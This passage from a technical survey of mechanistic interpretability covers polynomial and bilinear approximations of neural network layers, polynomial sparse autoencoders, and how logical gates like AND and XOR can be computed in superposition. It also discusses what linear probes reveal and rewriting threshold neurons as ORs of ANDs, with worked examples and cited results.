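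Part of the quadratic share comes from squares of single inputs rather than from interactions between inputs. If $z$ is a weighted sum of independent normal inputs, $z^2$ contains both squares such as $x_1^2$ and products such as $x_1x_2$. With ten equally weighted inputs, the squares account for a tenth of the quadratic variance.

### Converting a trained layer

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use averages of this kind to find the best linear or quadratic approximation to a whole MLP. They need only its weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs. With the MLP's two weight matrices written as $W_1$ and $W_2$, Stein's lemma implies that the best linear approximation has the matrix

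$$W_2\,\operatorname{diag}(p_1,\dots,p_m)\,W_1,$$

where $p_k$ is the average slope of neuron $k$. For a ReLU, this is how often the neuron is on. The matrix is therefore the MLP's Jacobian, averaged over the inputs. For the quadratic approximation, Belrose and Rigg prove a theorem that reduces the necessary averages over many variables to integrals over one.

They tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The variance the linear approximation missed began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic approximation's error hardly changed over the same period, so most of what the network added was second-order.

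The linear approximation also exposed a weakness of the original network. When Belrose and Rigg removed the approximation's four most important input directions from every image, the network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten reduced accuracy nearly to chance, although people could still read the digits. The approximation therefore captured directions that the network relies on, even for images unlike those it was trained on.

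The number of terms grows quickly. A quadratic in MNIST's 784 pixels has 307,720 second-order terms per output, and an exact fit to realistic inputs requires a covariance matrix with 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead started from the formula for independent standard normal inputs and improved the coefficients by gradient descent. They considered order 2 the highest feasible for large networks and left transformers to future work.

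Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps to predict the change that a whole transformer block makes to the activations. The $R^2$ was about 0.95 for every block of GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 halfway through and 0.93 in the last. Salfati measured errors relative to the squared size of the output instead of its variance, so a large constant component could make these figures higher than an ordinary $R^2$.

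### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer needs no approximation because it is already a polynomial. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$, and has no other activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to read such a layer. Its output in any chosen direction is

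$$x^{\mathsf T} Q x = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,x_i x_j,$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. If we have SAE features for the layer's input and output, we can rewrite $Q$ in terms of them and get one coefficient for every pair of input features. Adding biases gives the layer linear and constant terms too.

A matrix with hundreds of rows is still hard to read, so Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors:

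$$x^{\mathsf T} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

This writes the output as a weighted sum of squares, with no products between different eigenvectors. For the AND of two inputs coded as 0 or 1, it gives

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

When one input is on, both squares equal 1 and cancel. When both are on, the first square is 4 and the second is 0, so the output is 1. XOR needs only one eigenvector, since it equals $(x_1-x_2)^2$.

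Pearce and colleagues found the AND pattern in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories. One output feature responds to negations such as "not" and helps reverse the sentiment of the next word. Its largest coefficients are for pairs of a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature, and the coefficients for the squares of these features are negligible. The matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so its effects cancel, as in the formula.

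They chose this example by hand, but also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate features in general. In three language models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most features, which corresponds to more than 56% of the variance. The calculation included only inputs on which the feature was active, so it doesn't test whether the approximation stays low when the feature is off. The result depends heavily on the SAE. Training one SAE 16 times longer reduced its reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15, but raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59.

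The bilinear model performed almost as well as one with the widely used SwiGLU activation. When both were trained on the same amount of data, its loss was 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the SwiGLU model. With the same training time, the losses differed by 0.001. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually removing the nonlinearity from its gates during fine-tuning, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

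A single bilinear layer can't compute an AND of three inputs exactly, because that requires a third-order term. Stacking layers solves this but makes the combined polynomial much larger. Each layer can double the degree, so six layers can reach degree 64, without counting attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a way to work with such a polynomial as a tree of small tensors, without writing it out. This makes some calculations feasible but doesn't produce a short list of terms to read.

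### PolySAE

*PolySAE*, presented by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, puts the products in a sparse autoencoder instead of the network. The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE, so each feature still corresponds to a direction in the activations. The decoder adds second- and third-order terms to the usual weighted sum of features $A\mathbf{f}$:

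$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + A\mathbf{f} + \lambda_2\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\mathbf{u}_r\cdot\mathbf{f})^2\,\mathbf{c}_r + \lambda_3\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\mathbf{u}_r\cdot\mathbf{f})^3\,\mathbf{e}_r.$$

Expanding the square gives the square of each feature and the product of every pair of features. With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, far too many for each to have its own direction, so they share the $R$ directions $\mathbf{c}_r$. Typically $R = 64$ is enough. On GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add about 3% to the number of parameters.

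An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" with its own feature or with the sum of "star" and "coffee" features, but that sum looks the same whether the text names the company or just mentions a star and coffee. PolySAE uses the product of the two features instead. In a third-order example, it represents the name "Investing.com" by combining features for the ending "-ing", the stock market, and investing.

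Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE's features with those of ordinary SAEs by testing how well the best single feature identifies a property of a text, such as its language or the profession it describes. Across four language models and three SAE designs, PolySAE raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 8 points out of 100, with gains ranging from 0.7 to 12.3. The average gain fell to about 5.5 points when the classifier could use five features, so some of the improvement comes from PolySAE putting information into one feature when an ordinary SAE would spread it over several.

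However, PolySAE's reconstructions were no more accurate. Its error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in three. Since setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero gives an ordinary SAE, the best possible PolySAE can't be worse than the best ordinary SAE. If the activations contained a lot of second-order structure that an ordinary dictionary misses, we would expect the error to fall. These results suggest that the extra terms mainly change how the dictionary divides the same information into features.

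Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the products merely reflect which features occur together. The strength of a pair's term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both features were active, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between two features' activations in an ordinary SAE. The products therefore don't simply copy co-occurrence, but the comparison is uneven. Covariance measures joint activity almost by definition, whereas a term's strength depends only on the decoder's weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The content of the pairs is better evidence. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of them for how well they matched the compound concept that their two features suggest, and 12% scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

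In a steering test, adding the directions of two PolySAE features to GPT-2's activations made the intended compound word more likely in 71% of 324 cases. With "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline. The test used only the sum of the features' first-order directions, so it shows that those directions are useful for steering but doesn't test the product terms.

### Interactions in the representation and in the computation

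PolySAE describes how features combine within one activation vector, while a bilinear layer's matrix $Q$ describes how a layer computes new features from old ones. These can differ even in the same network. Suppose that an early layer computes the AND of "star" and "coffee" and writes the result in a direction of its own:

$$\mathbf{x} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + f_1f_2\,\mathbf{d}_3.$$

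An ordinary SAE can give the third direction its own feature, while PolySAE can use the product of the two features. Both descriptions fit equally well, as with a dedicated car feature for wheels and windows, so we can't infer from the choice between them how the early layer computed the AND. The next MLP may also multiply the two features even if the activation is $f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2$, with no product term.

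So a perfect additive reconstruction doesn't imply additive computation, and a product in the decoder doesn't identify the neurons that produced it. The SAE additivity residual instead measures how features combine in their effect on the model's output. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) puts the products in the encoder, so each feature is a quadratic function of the activations. These features can respond to curved or multi-dimensional shapes, and they reduced reconstruction error in language models. But they describe the activations at one point in the network, not the computation from one layer to the next.

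### A comparison from gene regulation

Biologists have asked the same question about genes. Many of their models are Boolean networks, in which each gene is on or off and a Boolean rule computes its next state from the states of the genes that regulate it. In *The nonlinearity of regulation in biological networks*, Manicka, Johnson and colleagues (2023) collected 137 published models and replaced each rule with a truncated Taylor expansion around the point where every input is 1/2. Because an on/off input differs from 1/2 by exactly 1/2, this is the Fourier expansion for inputs that are fair coin flips, written in different notation.

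They ran the original and truncated networks for 500 steps from 1,000 random starting states and compared the final states. With only first-order terms, the mean squared error averaged 0.025 for the biological models, about 0.05 for random networks with the same wiring and the same proportion of "on" outputs in each rule, and about 0.07 for random networks without those constraints. The biological models were easier to approximate than the random networks at every order. Even the random networks had low errors, so the 0.025 alone would not have shown that the biological models were unusually easy to approximate.

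Kadelka and Murrugarra (2024), in *Canalization reduces the nonlinearity of regulation in biological networks*, explained nearly all of the difference. An input is canalizing if one of its values fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. For example, switching off either input of an AND turns the output off, but no single input of an XOR can fix its output. Nearly all rules in the biological models have canalizing inputs. In some rules, further inputs become canalizing once the earlier ones have not fixed the output. When they generated random rules with the same number of these successive canalizing inputs as the biological rules, the resulting networks were about as easy to approximate as the biological ones.

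A rule in which every input eventually takes this role is a decision list that tests one input per condition, so it has both a short logical description and a good low-order approximation. The high-order results are less informative because a third-order expansion is exact for any rule with up to three inputs, and genes in such models average only about 2.5 inputs.

### Good average fits and rare failures

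An additive fit can explain 98% of the variance and still miss a rare gate, and quadratic terms don't necessarily help. Suppose a layer's output is

$$x_1 + 10\max(0,\,x_2 - 3),$$

with independent standard normal inputs. The second term is active on only one input in 741. The best linear approximation explains 98.0% of the variance and the best quadratic explains 98.1%. When the second term is active, it adds 2.8 to the output on average, but at a typical such input the quadratic predicts a contribution of about 0.3. Anyone who used the quadratic as a description of the layer would conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters.

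Polynomial approximations are also inaccurate far from typical inputs. The best quadratic for a ReLU with zero bias is roughly $0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z^2$. At $z = -4$ it gives 1.4 instead of 0, and at $z = 10$ it gives 25 instead of 10.

Similar failures appear when researchers replace parts of real language models. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear approximation and measured the increase in perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token.

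| Model | Cheapest MLP to replace | Most expensive MLP to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (first layer excluded) | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

The replacement made almost no difference for most tokens, and a small minority accounted for much of the degradation. Balogh could not predict which tokens these would be from the words alone. A list of tokens that needed the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles was nearly useless on another set, and the degradation for the same tokens had a correlation of 0.04 between the two sets.

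Adding higher-order terms may not fix these cases. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) took the tokens on which GPT-2 Small's MLP is most nonlinear and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to what the linear approximation missed. The polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Balogh attributes this to neurons that act as switches. In layer 11, one neuron is on for 94.7% of tokens when seven particular others are all off, and for 0.5% when all seven are on. Removing the MLP's output raised perplexity by 43.3% when all seven were off and by 10.1% when all seven were on.

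The switching pattern is convincing, but the polynomial fits are weaker evidence. The fits used only the 50 directions in which the MLP's input varies most, and such directions can leave out most of what matters. Salfati found that keeping eight directions with about 95% of the variance in several GPT-2 blocks raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. A full cubic in 50 variables also has 23,426 coefficients, and there were only about 7,000 tokens to fit them. A quadratic derived from the MLP's weights, as in Belrose and Rigg's method, would be a fairer test.

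Errors also build up when we replace several layers, so a good polynomial for each layer doesn't give us a good one for the whole network. Replacing only the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised its perplexity by 1.71. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, the fit fell from an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement slightly changed the inputs to the later blocks, which made their linear maps less accurate.

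One remedy is to use the approximation only where it works. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the linear map and the full MLP for each token. In GPT-2 models, the classifier sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. This could save computation but is less helpful for interpretation, because the tokens that most need an explanation still go through the original MLP.

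## Logical gates computed in superposition

The switch that Balogh found in GPT-2 Small involved eight neurons, so nobody could have found it by looking at a single neuron's weights. In theory, a layer can spread every gate over many neurons and use every neuron in hundreds of gates. It can then compute far more ANDs than it has neurons, if only a few features are on at a time. But the gates interfere with one another, and this interference can look like interactions between features.

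### The universal AND

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a task they call the universal AND, which is to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ on/off features. The obvious solution has one neuron for each pair,

$$\text{ReLU}(x_a + x_b - 1),$$

which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

In this construction, each neuron reads a random set of features, including each feature with a small probability $p$. Its weight is 1 on the features it reads and 0 on the rest. Every neuron has a bias of $-1$, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of the features it reads are on. To read off the AND of features $a$ and $b$, we average the outputs of all the neurons that read both. When both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a neuron's output is nonzero only if it also reads other active features, and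 averaging reduces these errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and $p = 5\%$. Each neuron reads about 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs. Any two features share about 25 neurons. The table gives the average read-out for one pair when exactly three features are on.

| Features $a$ and $b$ | Other features on | Correct value | Average read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
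| one on | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| neither on | 3 | 0 | 0.007 |

The largest error comes from the middle row. With $a$ on and $b$ off, a neuron connected to both switches on if it is also connected to at least one of the other two active features, and each has a 5% chance of being connected to it. With neither on, the neuron must be connected to at least two active features. If we quadruple the number of neurons and lower $p$ so that each pair still shares 25 neurons, the error in the middle row halves.

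A cutoff of 1/2 turns the read-out into an almost perfect AND. When only one of the two features is on, the read-out for a pair that shares 25 neurons gives a false alarm on about one in 1.3 million inputs. Pairs that share fewer neurons have more false alarms because the read-out averages over fewer neurons. With ten shared neurons, the rate is about one in 3,000. So 10,000 neurons compute nearly half a million gates, with occasional errors.

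Hänni and colleagues prove that, if the number of active features stays fixed, $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are enough, up to a constant, for an error below $\varepsilon$. With the constant set to 1, that is over five million neurons for 1,000 features even at $\varepsilon = 1$, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer. The theorem becomes useful only for much larger $m$, but the example shows that similar wiring can work for much smaller $m$ if we accept rare errors.

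Hänni and colleagues count a feature as computed only if some weighted sum of the activations is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value on every allowed input. A flat surface that separates the "on" cases from the "off" cases isn't enough, because the gap between them could be arbitrarily small. The researchers give an example in which two features are separable but no MLP layer can make even their AND separable.

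The same idea works for larger gates. An AND of $n$ features needs a bias of $-(n-1)$ and denser connections, because with the numbers above, a group of three features would share only about one neuron. Any Boolean function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs (its Möbius expansion), so one wide layer can make every small logical formula readable at once.

When the inputs are themselves in superposition, as in a real network, a single layer needs on the order of $\sqrt m$ neurons, ignoring powers of $\log m$. For many consecutive layers, Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers to correct the accumulated errors, and the required width rises to about $m^{2/3}$.

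### Gates in random layers

These ANDs can be readable in a layer that was neither trained nor designed to compute them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random normal weights and zero biases represents the AND of every pair, with an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

To see why, let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the weights from features $a$ and $b$ to a neuron. Count the neuron's output positively if the two weights have the same sign and negatively if they don't, then average over all neurons. If only $a$ is on, the output doesn't depend on $w_b$, whose sign is a coin flip, so the average is close to zero. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel, so the neurons that count positively have larger outputs on average. With weights of standard deviation 1 and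 no other features on,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(w_a w_b)\,\text{ReLU}(w_a x_a + w_b x_b)\big] \approx \begin{cases}0.234 & \text{if both are on,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dividing by 0.234 gives the AND. With 1,000 neurons, the typical error is about 0.13 when both features are on and 0.10 when only one is. Other active features add more noise.

Each individual feature is also readable from such a layer, by counting outputs according to the sign of the feature's weight. XOR equals $x_a + x_b - 2x_ax_b$, so it is readable too. Researchers train classifiers called linear probes to read a property from a weighted sum of activations. A probe that finds "$a$ and $b$" or "$a$ xor $b$" might therefore have found a direction that the network doesn't use.

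### The debate over XOR probes

Marks (2024), in the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested this on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", each with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. The model has no obvious reason to compute the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", which is true when exactly one of them holds. Yet a linear probe could read this XOR from a middle layer with near-perfect accuracy on statements the probe wasn't trained on.

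If every XOR were as prominent as the basic features, probes would generalise badly. Suppose we train a probe for $a$ on data where $b$ is always off, so that $a$ and "$a$ xor $b$" are identical. The probe then relies equally on both directions. When $b$ is on, the XOR has the opposite value to $a$, so the two directions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Real probes usually do better, and one likely reason is that activations vary less along XOR directions. In Marks's data, the two basic features appeared among the three directions of greatest variation, while their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards.

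Random gates are a natural explanation, suggested by Hänni and colleagues, but an earlier experiment by Marks gives some evidence against it. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still read the two basic features but not their XOR. Accuracy on XOR didn't exceed 75%, which a probe for OR would also achieve, since OR and XOR differ only when both features are on. However, the probe had only about 2,400 training examples for 5,120 input activations, so it could easily have missed a faint XOR direction.

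Other results in the discussion were mixed. One commenter used a different model and a similar XOR, and got at most 75%. Another reported that the small model Pythia-70m beat 75% only in its last layer at one stage of training. A third simulated random ReLU layers and found that XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, which may be common in transformers. One suggested explanation was that a trained network computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is on, because the two computations share neurons and attention heads. A probe could detect such a systematic difference, and shuffling the weights would destroy it. This explanation fits the evidence best because it explains why the trained network has the XOR and the shuffled one doesn't, but nobody in the discussion tested it directly.

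Later studies have tested more generally whether models use what probes can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and ranks them both by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlap by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that, across 32 language models, the syntactic features that probes find do not predict how well a model does on tests of syntax.

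Neither study looked at XORs, but both support the general point that a successful probe is not evidence that the network uses what the probe detects. To show that a network uses an XOR, we would have to change the activation along the XOR direction without changing the readings of $a$ and $b$, then check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the XOR.

### How many neurons the gates need

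Universal AND makes every pair readable, but a network that goes on computing has to pass selected results to the next layer, again in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many neurons it takes to compute $m'$ chosen ANDs when the inputs, the neurons and the outputs are all in superposition. Their answer lies between two bounds that are close together:

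$$\text{at least order } \sqrt{m'\log m'}, \qquad \text{at most order } \sqrt{m'}\,\log m'.$$

The lower bound comes from counting the ways to choose $m'$ pairs of features, since the network's weights must specify which choice it computes. For example, there are about $499{,}500^{1000}$ ordered lists of 1,000 pairs from 1,000 features, so the weights must contain at least 18,900 bits of information. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 2,400 weights, or a square matrix with 49 rows. In general, the weights must contain on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. Since $n$ neurons have about $n^2$ weights per layer, $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. The argument makes no assumption about the activation function, and a version of it allows the network to make some errors.

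The universal AND of Hänni and colleagues can use far fewer neurons without contradicting this. Its inputs are not in superposition, so its weight matrix has a row for every neuron and a column for each of the $m$ features. It also always computes the ANDs of all pairs, and a separate readout supplies the weights that pick out a particular pair.

A network needs far more neurons to compute features than dimensions to store them. About $\log m'$ dimensions are enough to store $m'$ features, if few are on at a time. Ignoring constants, a million features need about 14 dimensions to store, while computing a million ANDs takes at least 3,700 neurons, and 13,800 are enough. A layer with $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ outputs, which for 4,096 neurons is two million. Researchers at Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion for whole circuits. The number of small networks that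 fit inside a large one depends on the networks' parameter counts, not their neuron counts.

Adler and Shavit prove the upper bound with an explicit network that makes no errors, so layers can be stacked without error correction between them. When each input affects only a few outputs, the network first copies the two inputs of each AND onto a small set of neurons, called a channel, assigned to that output. Channels overlap, but each is distinct enough to decode.

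These results depend on sparsity. If $v$ features can be on at once, the size of their construction is multiplied by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$, where $v2^v$ alone is 10,240 when $v = 10$. They note that without any limit on $v$, computing the ANDs in one layer with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption about how hard it is to compare all pairs in a set of vectors.

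### Few errors or none

These bounds leave out constants, but we now know them for one threshold layer. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) store $m$ features as random directions in $d$ dimensions and switch on a random set of $k$. Each pair of features has its own threshold neuron, which adds its readings of the two and compares the total with a cutoff. Without interference, the total would be 0, 1 or 2, so the natural cutoff is 3/2. Since every gate has its own neuron, the result concerns how large $d$ must be, not how many neurons are needed.

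The required dimension depends on whether we want the expected number of wrong gates to approach zero or the probability that every gate is right to approach 1. The table gives the dimension when $k$ is tiny compared with $m$, and in brackets the value of the paper's more detailed formula for 10 active features out of a million.

| Requirement | Cutoff at 3/2 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | $16\,k\log m$ (2,579) | $4\,k\log m$ (1,518) |
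| No error in any gate, almost always | $8\,k\log m$ (2,192) | $2\,k\log m$ (1,368) |

We can derive the first column as follows. Interference gives each reading a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the sum of a pair's readings has one of about $\sqrt{2k/d}$. The gates most at risk are the roughly $km$ pairs with one feature on, which fail if interference adds 1/2. For a normal variable, this has probability about $e^{-d/(16k)}$. The expected number of failures is about $km\,e^{-d/(16k)}$, which becomes small once $d$ exceeds $16k\log(km)$, or about $16k\log m$.

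The $km$ gates share readings, because each active feature takes part in a gate with every inactive one, but that calculation treats their interference as independent. All of these gates are correct as long as the largest error among the $k$ active readings plus the largest among the $m-k$ inactive ones is below 1/2. The largest inactive error is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations, and the largest active error is negligible when $k$ is tiny, which gives $8k\log m$. Li and colleagues call the independent case a ball and the shared case a box, after the shapes that the extreme pairs of readings fill.

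Errors therefore come in bursts. Most inputs produce none, but occasionally one active feature has an unusually high reading and a huge number of its gates fail together. In one simulation with 1,024 active features and an extremely large dictionary, all 4,096 random draws were free of errors, while the expected number of errors, calculated exactly, was about $2.8\times10^{19}$. An average error rate and a test on a few thousand inputs can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer.

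The best cutoff is above 3/2, because far more pairs have only one feature on than both, and a higher cutoff gives that larger group more room for error. Even with the best cutoff, detecting ANDs directly takes $50k\log k$ dimensions when $m = k^4$, whereas $18k\log k$ are enough to recover each feature with its own threshold neuron first and then combine the recovered features exactly.

The assumption that active features are a random set is optimistic. Li and colleagues show that if someone can choose the active features after seeing the directions, the required dimension grows as $k^2\log m$ instead of $k\log m$. Real features lie between these two cases, since features that occur together can also have similar directions, as "liked" and "loved" did in the crosscoder.

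### Reading a formula from the signs of the weights

The constructions so far show what a network could do. It is harder to establish whether training produces anything similar. One toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that its advantage came from noise in the setup that mixed the inputs together.

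Small networks trained on logical formulas provide better evidence. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe a scheme they call feature channel coding, which closely resembles the channels in Adler and Shavit's construction. The inputs to a gate have positive weights to the same set of neurons, which acts as a code for the gate. We can find the formula from the signs of the weights alone, by grouping inputs whose positive weights go to the same neurons, without running the network or training an SAE.

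For example, suppose the formula is an OR of six ANDs, each with two inputs of its own, and the layer has four neurons, each with a bias of $-1$. For each AND, the table lists the neurons to which both of its inputs have weight 1. All other weights are zero.

| AND | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | + | + | | |
| $x_3, x_4$ | + | | + | |
| $x_5, x_6$ | + | | | + |
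| $x_7, x_8$ | | + | + | |
| $x_9, x_{10}$ | | + | | + |
| $x_{11}, x_{12}$ | | | + | + |

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, neurons 1 and 2 each output 1, for a total of 2. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are on, only neuron 1 receives both, so the total is 1. A final cutoff of 1.5 is therefore correct whenever at most two inputs are on, and four neurons have computed six ANDs. Each neuron is hard to interpret by itself because it responds to combinations of six inputs, but the columns together show the formula. The scheme fails when too many inputs are on. For example, $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_7$ belong to different ANDs, but together they switch on neurons 1, 2 and 3 and produce a false positive.

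Adler and colleagues found such codes in networks trained by gradient descent. The tasks included ORs of ANDs, ANDs of ORs, and detecting four in a row, which is an OR of four-input ANDs, one for each position. The codes also explained why smaller networks fail. With fewer neurons or more clauses, fewer codes per clause fit into the weights, and accuracy breaks down below about two. Two might be the limit because, in the example, giving each AND only one neuron would force six ANDs to share four neurons, and the network couldn't tell apart two ANDs on the same neuron.

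The title of the 2026 conference version, *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, better reflects its scope, which is small networks whose inputs are the variables of the formula. In a language model, we would first have to find the features, and any error in the dictionary of features would change the signs. The method has still been useful for controlled experiments. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two-layer networks to check directly in the weights whether methods for erasing knowledge really erase it.

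### Interference that looks like interaction

Take the 10,000-neuron layer again, and suppose that one of the 25 neurons shared by $a$ and $b$ also reads a third feature, $c$. With no other features on, the read-out for $a$ and $b$ is exactly

$$x_ax_b + 0.04\,(x_ax_c + x_bx_c - x_ax_bx_c).$$

The first term is the gate and the rest is interference. The function contains an interaction between $a$ and $c$, although it is not useful for the network's computation here.

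How much this distorts a measurement depends on the inputs. On a prompt with all three features on, we can keep or remove each with probability 1/2. The Fourier coefficient for $a$ and $b$ is then 0.245, and each unwanted coefficient has magnitude 0.005, so the gate stands out. On a prompt with $a$ and $c$ but not $b$, the read-out is $0.04\,x_ax_c$. Its first-order share is 67%, as for any two-input AND. Shares of variance don't depend on the size of the effect, so we also need to report that size to distinguish a gate the network relies on from slight interference.

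On ordinary sparse data, with a random three of the 1,000 features on, $a$ and $b$ are both on in only one input out of 166,500. Small interference errors on the other inputs add up, so the true AND explains just 2% of the variance of the read-out. But applying a cutoff of 1/2 to the read-out recovers the AND almost exactly. Anyone who regressed the raw read-out on products of features would find thousands of small terms and might conclude that the gate hardly exists.

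A cutoff inside the network can also change the order of the unwanted terms. Suppose a single AND neuron picks up a tenth of feature $c$ because their directions overlap:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_a + x_b + 0.1x_c - 1).$$

The gate outputs 0.1 when $a$ and $c$ are on without $b$. Lowering the bias to $-1.1$ removes this error and leaves $0.9\,x_ax_b + 0.1\,x_ax_bx_c$, so $c$ affects the output only when $a$ and $b are both on. In the ordinary polynomial, a three-variable term has replaced the unwanted two-variable term. A small high-order term in a trained network could therefore be a side effect of suppressing interference.

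Interference in the weights themselves is hard to filter out. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and recover them. When they trained two simple networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points, the useful connections were positive in both, but the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and unwanted connections overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. Measuring how much each connection lowers the network's loss would distinguish them, but the number of connections grows as the square of the number of features, so a dictionary of tens of millions of features has too many to measure.

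Comparing two networks could also help test interactions. If we train the same model twice and match up the features, a pair term that the task requires should appear in both networks, while one caused by overlapping directions usually should not. The test isn't perfect, because Olah, Turner and Conerly found that interference becomes more regular in fully trained toy networks. Training a large language model twice would also take a lot of compute.

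Networks may also remove some interference themselves. Hänni and colleagues cite earlier experiments on GPT-2 small, in which small changes to an activation hardly affected the output, as weak evidence of error correction. If they are right, derivatives and small interventions will understate how strongly features interact, because later layers cancel small changes but not large ones.

Whether a description of the network should include interference depends on what the description is for. Interference terms affect the network's behavior and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. A description meant to predict such failures has to include these terms. But if we want to know what the network has learned to compute, Olah, Turner and Conerly would prefer to leave them out, though they are not fully convinced that this is safe.

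## Rewriting a threshold neuron in AND and OR

Adler and colleagues could read formulas from the signs of the weights because their networks had learned short combinations of ANDs and ORs. A neuron that counts how many of its inputs are on has no such short formula, even though counting is one of the simplest things a threshold neuron can do.

### Majority as an OR of ANDs

A single threshold gate can compute "at least 11 of these 21 inputs are on." We can also write this function as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each of the 352,716 sets of 11 inputs. No shorter list of ANDs works. When exactly 11 inputs are on, some AND in the list must be true, and it has to include all 11. If it left one out, we could switch that input off and the AND would still be true with only 10 inputs on. Each set of 11 therefore needs its own AND.

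Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit this result to Quine, who proved it in 1954. Majority is the worst case among monotone functions, where switching an input on never turns the output off, and it needs about $2\times10^{29}$ ANDs for 101 inputs. The worst case among all Boolean functions is parity, which needs $2^{n-1}$ ANDs, or 1,048,576 for 21 inputs.

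### Adding layers

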